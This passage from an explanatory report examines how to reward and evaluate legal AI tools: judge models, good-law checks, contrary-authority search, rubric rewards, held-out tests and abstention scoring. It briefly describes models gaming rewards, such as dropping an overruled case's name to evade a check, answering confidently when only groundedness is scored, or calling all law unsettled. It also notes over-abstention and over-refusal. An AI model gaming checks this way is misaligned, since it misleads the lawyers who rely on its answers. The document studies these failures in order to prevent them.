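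### Better judges and better models

Liu and colleagues cite evidence that finding a more accurate automatic judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the experiment they cite, from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), the judge that agreed best with a stronger judge did not consistently train the best model.

They used medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each question. A judge model checked each response against the rubric, and the resulting score became the reward. They screened 52 judges and chose 12 for training. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as references, both for measuring the judges' agreement and for scoring the trained models. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on the harder medical tasks:

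| Judge used in training | Agreement with references (F1) | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, judging itself | About 0.76 | Lower than before training |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | Low, but higher than before training |

Two judges with similar agreement had opposite effects. Agreement still helped identify a very weak judge such as LFM2 24B, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim that all judges are interchangeable.

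This may be because the training method compares responses to the same question. If a judge wrongly denies a point to all eight responses, it makes eight mistakes but leaves their order unchanged. Another judge might make only one mistake but rank the worst response first.

Cheap judges often did well. On the legal tasks, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored within two points (out of 100) of the best result. On medical tasks, grading with Gemma cost $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat their runs to measure random variation, so small differences mean little. Their only human standard was a check of 50 labels, and they didn't test whether the models had learned to exploit a judge's biases.

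The choice of judge can still matter. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the judge meaningfully changed the trained model, even with the same rubric. But even a good judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. In the medical example from *Checking the Checkers*, a strong judge prevented the rise in wrongly credited items, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. For the same reason, a judge that was better at assessing support would still accept the *Casey* answer.

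### Checking whether authorities are good law

The remedies address different errors and have different costs:

| Remedy | Errors it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Good-law check | Overruled cases, repealed or amended statutes | Access to a citator and to dated versions of statutes |
| Search for contrary authority | Missing exceptions, later or higher rulings | Extra searches and model calls for each answer |
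| Reward for support and correctness | Supported but false answers | Expert answers or rubrics for training questions |
| Separate evaluation | Improvement in the training score alone | Lawyers' time before each release |
| Credit for abstention | Guesses | Questions left unanswered |

A good-law check should cover every authority an answer relies on, including those it doesn't cite. For the *Casey* answer, a program would list both *Reynolds* and *Casey*, look them up in a citator, and find that *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*. It would then have to check whether the claim relies on the overruled point.

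Each lookup is cheap for a company that owns a citator, but other developers would need a licence. Checking statutes requires a record of which text was in force on which date. The German tests by Prior and colleagues are fairly good evidence that using these dates improves answers. For cases, the errors that Magesh and colleagues documented show what a check could catch, but not how much accuracy would rise if developers used the check in training.

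If the check were used as a reward, a model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the name of an overruled case while still stating its rule. The check therefore has to trace unsourced claims back to the documents the model retrieved, but it will still miss rules that the model reproduces from training.

### Searching for contrary authority

A contrary search starts from the draft answer and looks for reasons it might be wrong, whereas an ordinary retriever looks for documents that resemble the question. For the claim that undue burden is the federal test, a contrary search would look for decisions that reject or limit the test, and *Dobbs* should be among the first results. It could also find the exception after the "However" in the article on gun purchases. Contrary search resembles the debate that Menick and colleagues proposed for GopherCite.

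An answer with five claims might need five extra searches and a judgement on each result. Weighing the results is harder than finding them, because they will include dissents, losing arguments and lower-court decisions that don't affect the rule. If a program penalised an answer for every contrary passage, it would reject sound answers on any much-litigated question. It has to account for which court made each ruling, when, and whether the ruling binds the relevant court. Finding no contrary passage is also only weak evidence that a claim is correct, because the search may have missed the decision that matters.

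### Rewarding support and correctness together

A rubric can give credit for correct law and for good sources in the same reward. Here is an invented one for the question about abortion regulations:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that rational-basis review applies | 10 |
| Names *Dobbs* as the authority | 5 |
| Supports its claims with passages from the sources | 3 |
| Presents undue burden as the current test | −10 |

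For medical tasks, Plesner and colleagues calculated the reward by dividing the total points earned by the positive points available, which are 18 here. Under this formula, the *Casey* answer would earn (3 − 10) ÷ 18 = −0.39. A correct answer from memory, without sources, would earn 15 ÷ 18 = 0.83, and a correct answer with sources would earn 1.

The medical agent that Chen and colleagues trained is the best evidence for rewarding both accuracy and support, because adding the reward for support did not reduce its accuracy. However, their formula ranked a fully supported wrong answer above a correct answer with one unsupported claim, and a legal developer should avoid that ranking.

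This remedy requires experts to write an answer or a rubric for every training question. The legal training set in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues had only 225 tasks. Someone also has to update the rubrics when the law changes. For example, a rubric on abortion law from May 2022 would have rewarded answers that applied the undue burden test, which the Supreme Court abandoned the next month.

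### A separate evaluation

A developer who compares many versions on one test will tend to pick one whose score overstates its accuracy. Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 65% and each answers 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 70% on average. Versions of the same tool share many errors, which usually makes the overestimate smaller but does not remove it.

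Liu and colleagues recommend fixing the tool's version and the acceptance standard before anyone opens the final test. If the developer changes the tool in response to the result, the next acceptance decision needs new questions. Grading another 200 answers at 45 minutes each takes 150 hours. The researchers argue that a cheap judge may be good enough to start training but doesn't replace this independent test.

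Testing a legal tool on new questions isn't enough if the score still measures only groundedness. The final evaluation should measure correctness, and lawyers who had no part in designing the reward should do the grading.

Testing should also cover the product that lawyers use, including its search system and display. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, found that none of eleven influential benchmarks scores whether an output helps the user check it. In their experiment, the same instruction to support checking raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A vendor could test whether its product helps lawyers check answers by giving them answers with known errors and recording how many they catch and how long it takes. This would measure a benefit of citations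 that accuracy scores leave out.

### Credit for abstention

Ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a score but never lower it. They want developers of the main benchmarks to change this scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the scores that reward guessing.

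Their alternative sets a confidence threshold *t* and tells the model what it is. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being correct, the expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The denominator is positive, so answering beats abstaining only when *q* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 80% sure, the choice depends on the threshold:

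| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at *q* = 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

A threshold of 0.9 suits a use in which one wrong answer does as much harm as nine correct ones do good.

In the invented example, the trained tool gave 133 correct answers and 67 wrong ones. At *t* = 0.75, its score is 133 − 3 × 67 = −68. If it had abstained on all 60 questions about changed law and false premises, it would have given 118 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, for a score of 52. Ordinary accuracy would have fallen from 66.5% to 59%, so a developer using ordinary accuracy would have rejected the more cautious tool.

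Training a model to follow the threshold has been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model in an earlier experiment did not follow it. The training method, GRPO, takes each reward's difference from the average for its group of responses and divides it by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain. The wrong ones then get −1 and the abstentions +1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only if a group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions.

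He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, because the penalty grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, and scaled them down further as training went on. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still well short of the 90% requested. The tests covered mathematics, science and general facts, not law.

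Other rewards avoid the unlimited penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is 2*q* − 1, so the threshold is again *t*. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states its confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. A lawyer could then decide how much confidence to require.

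None of these formulas helps if the label measures the wrong thing. If "correct" means "supported by the documents", a model that has found *Reynolds* can be 95% sure of earning the point, so it will answer confidently that undue burden is still the test.

Abstaining too often is also a failure. Ask Practical Law AI, for example, left many questions unanswered. Desai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in safety tests, where models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer should report the share of questions answered alongside the accuracy of the answers. The developer should also count a long response that never reaches a conclusion as an abstention, because a legal model has already learned to write such responses.

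### When lawyers disagree about the answer

All of these tests assume that lawyers can say which answers are correct. But appeals courts sometimes interpret the same federal statute differently, and an opinion may lack a majority for its reasoning, so two competent lawyers can label the same answer differently. Graders in the study by Magesh and colleagues sometimes disagreed even on questions chosen because they had clear answers in most cases. One could object that correctness is therefore just another proxy, which stands in for the graders' opinions.

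When courts disagree about a legal question, an answer can be judged on whether it states the disagreement. If federal appeals courts are divided on whether employers must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult, a correct answer to a general question describes the division and names courts on each side. If the client is in a circuit whose court has decided the issue, a correct answer gives that court's rule. A grader can check both without deciding which courts have the better argument. Describing a real dispute should score higher than abstaining, because the lawyer learns from it what she has to argue.

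The reply works only if the grader also checks that the dispute is real. In its answer about *Lapham*, Lexis+ AI described a settled question as open. If the grader credited every mention of disagreement, a model could learn to call all law unsettled.

Lawyers may still disagree about whether a question is settled. Bean and colleagues recommend measures that preserve the variation in subjective labels instead of reducing it to a single verdict. A developer could have several lawyers label the difficult questions independently and publish how many chose each label. The developer could also report accuracy separately for the questions on which the lawyers agreed, and give little weight to small improvements on the disputed ones.

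Disagreement of this kind limits how precisely anyone can measure accuracy, but it doesn't excuse the errors that groundedness scores are most likely to miss. For example, it was settled in 2024 that *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*, even though American lawyers could still argue about whether *Dobbs* was right.
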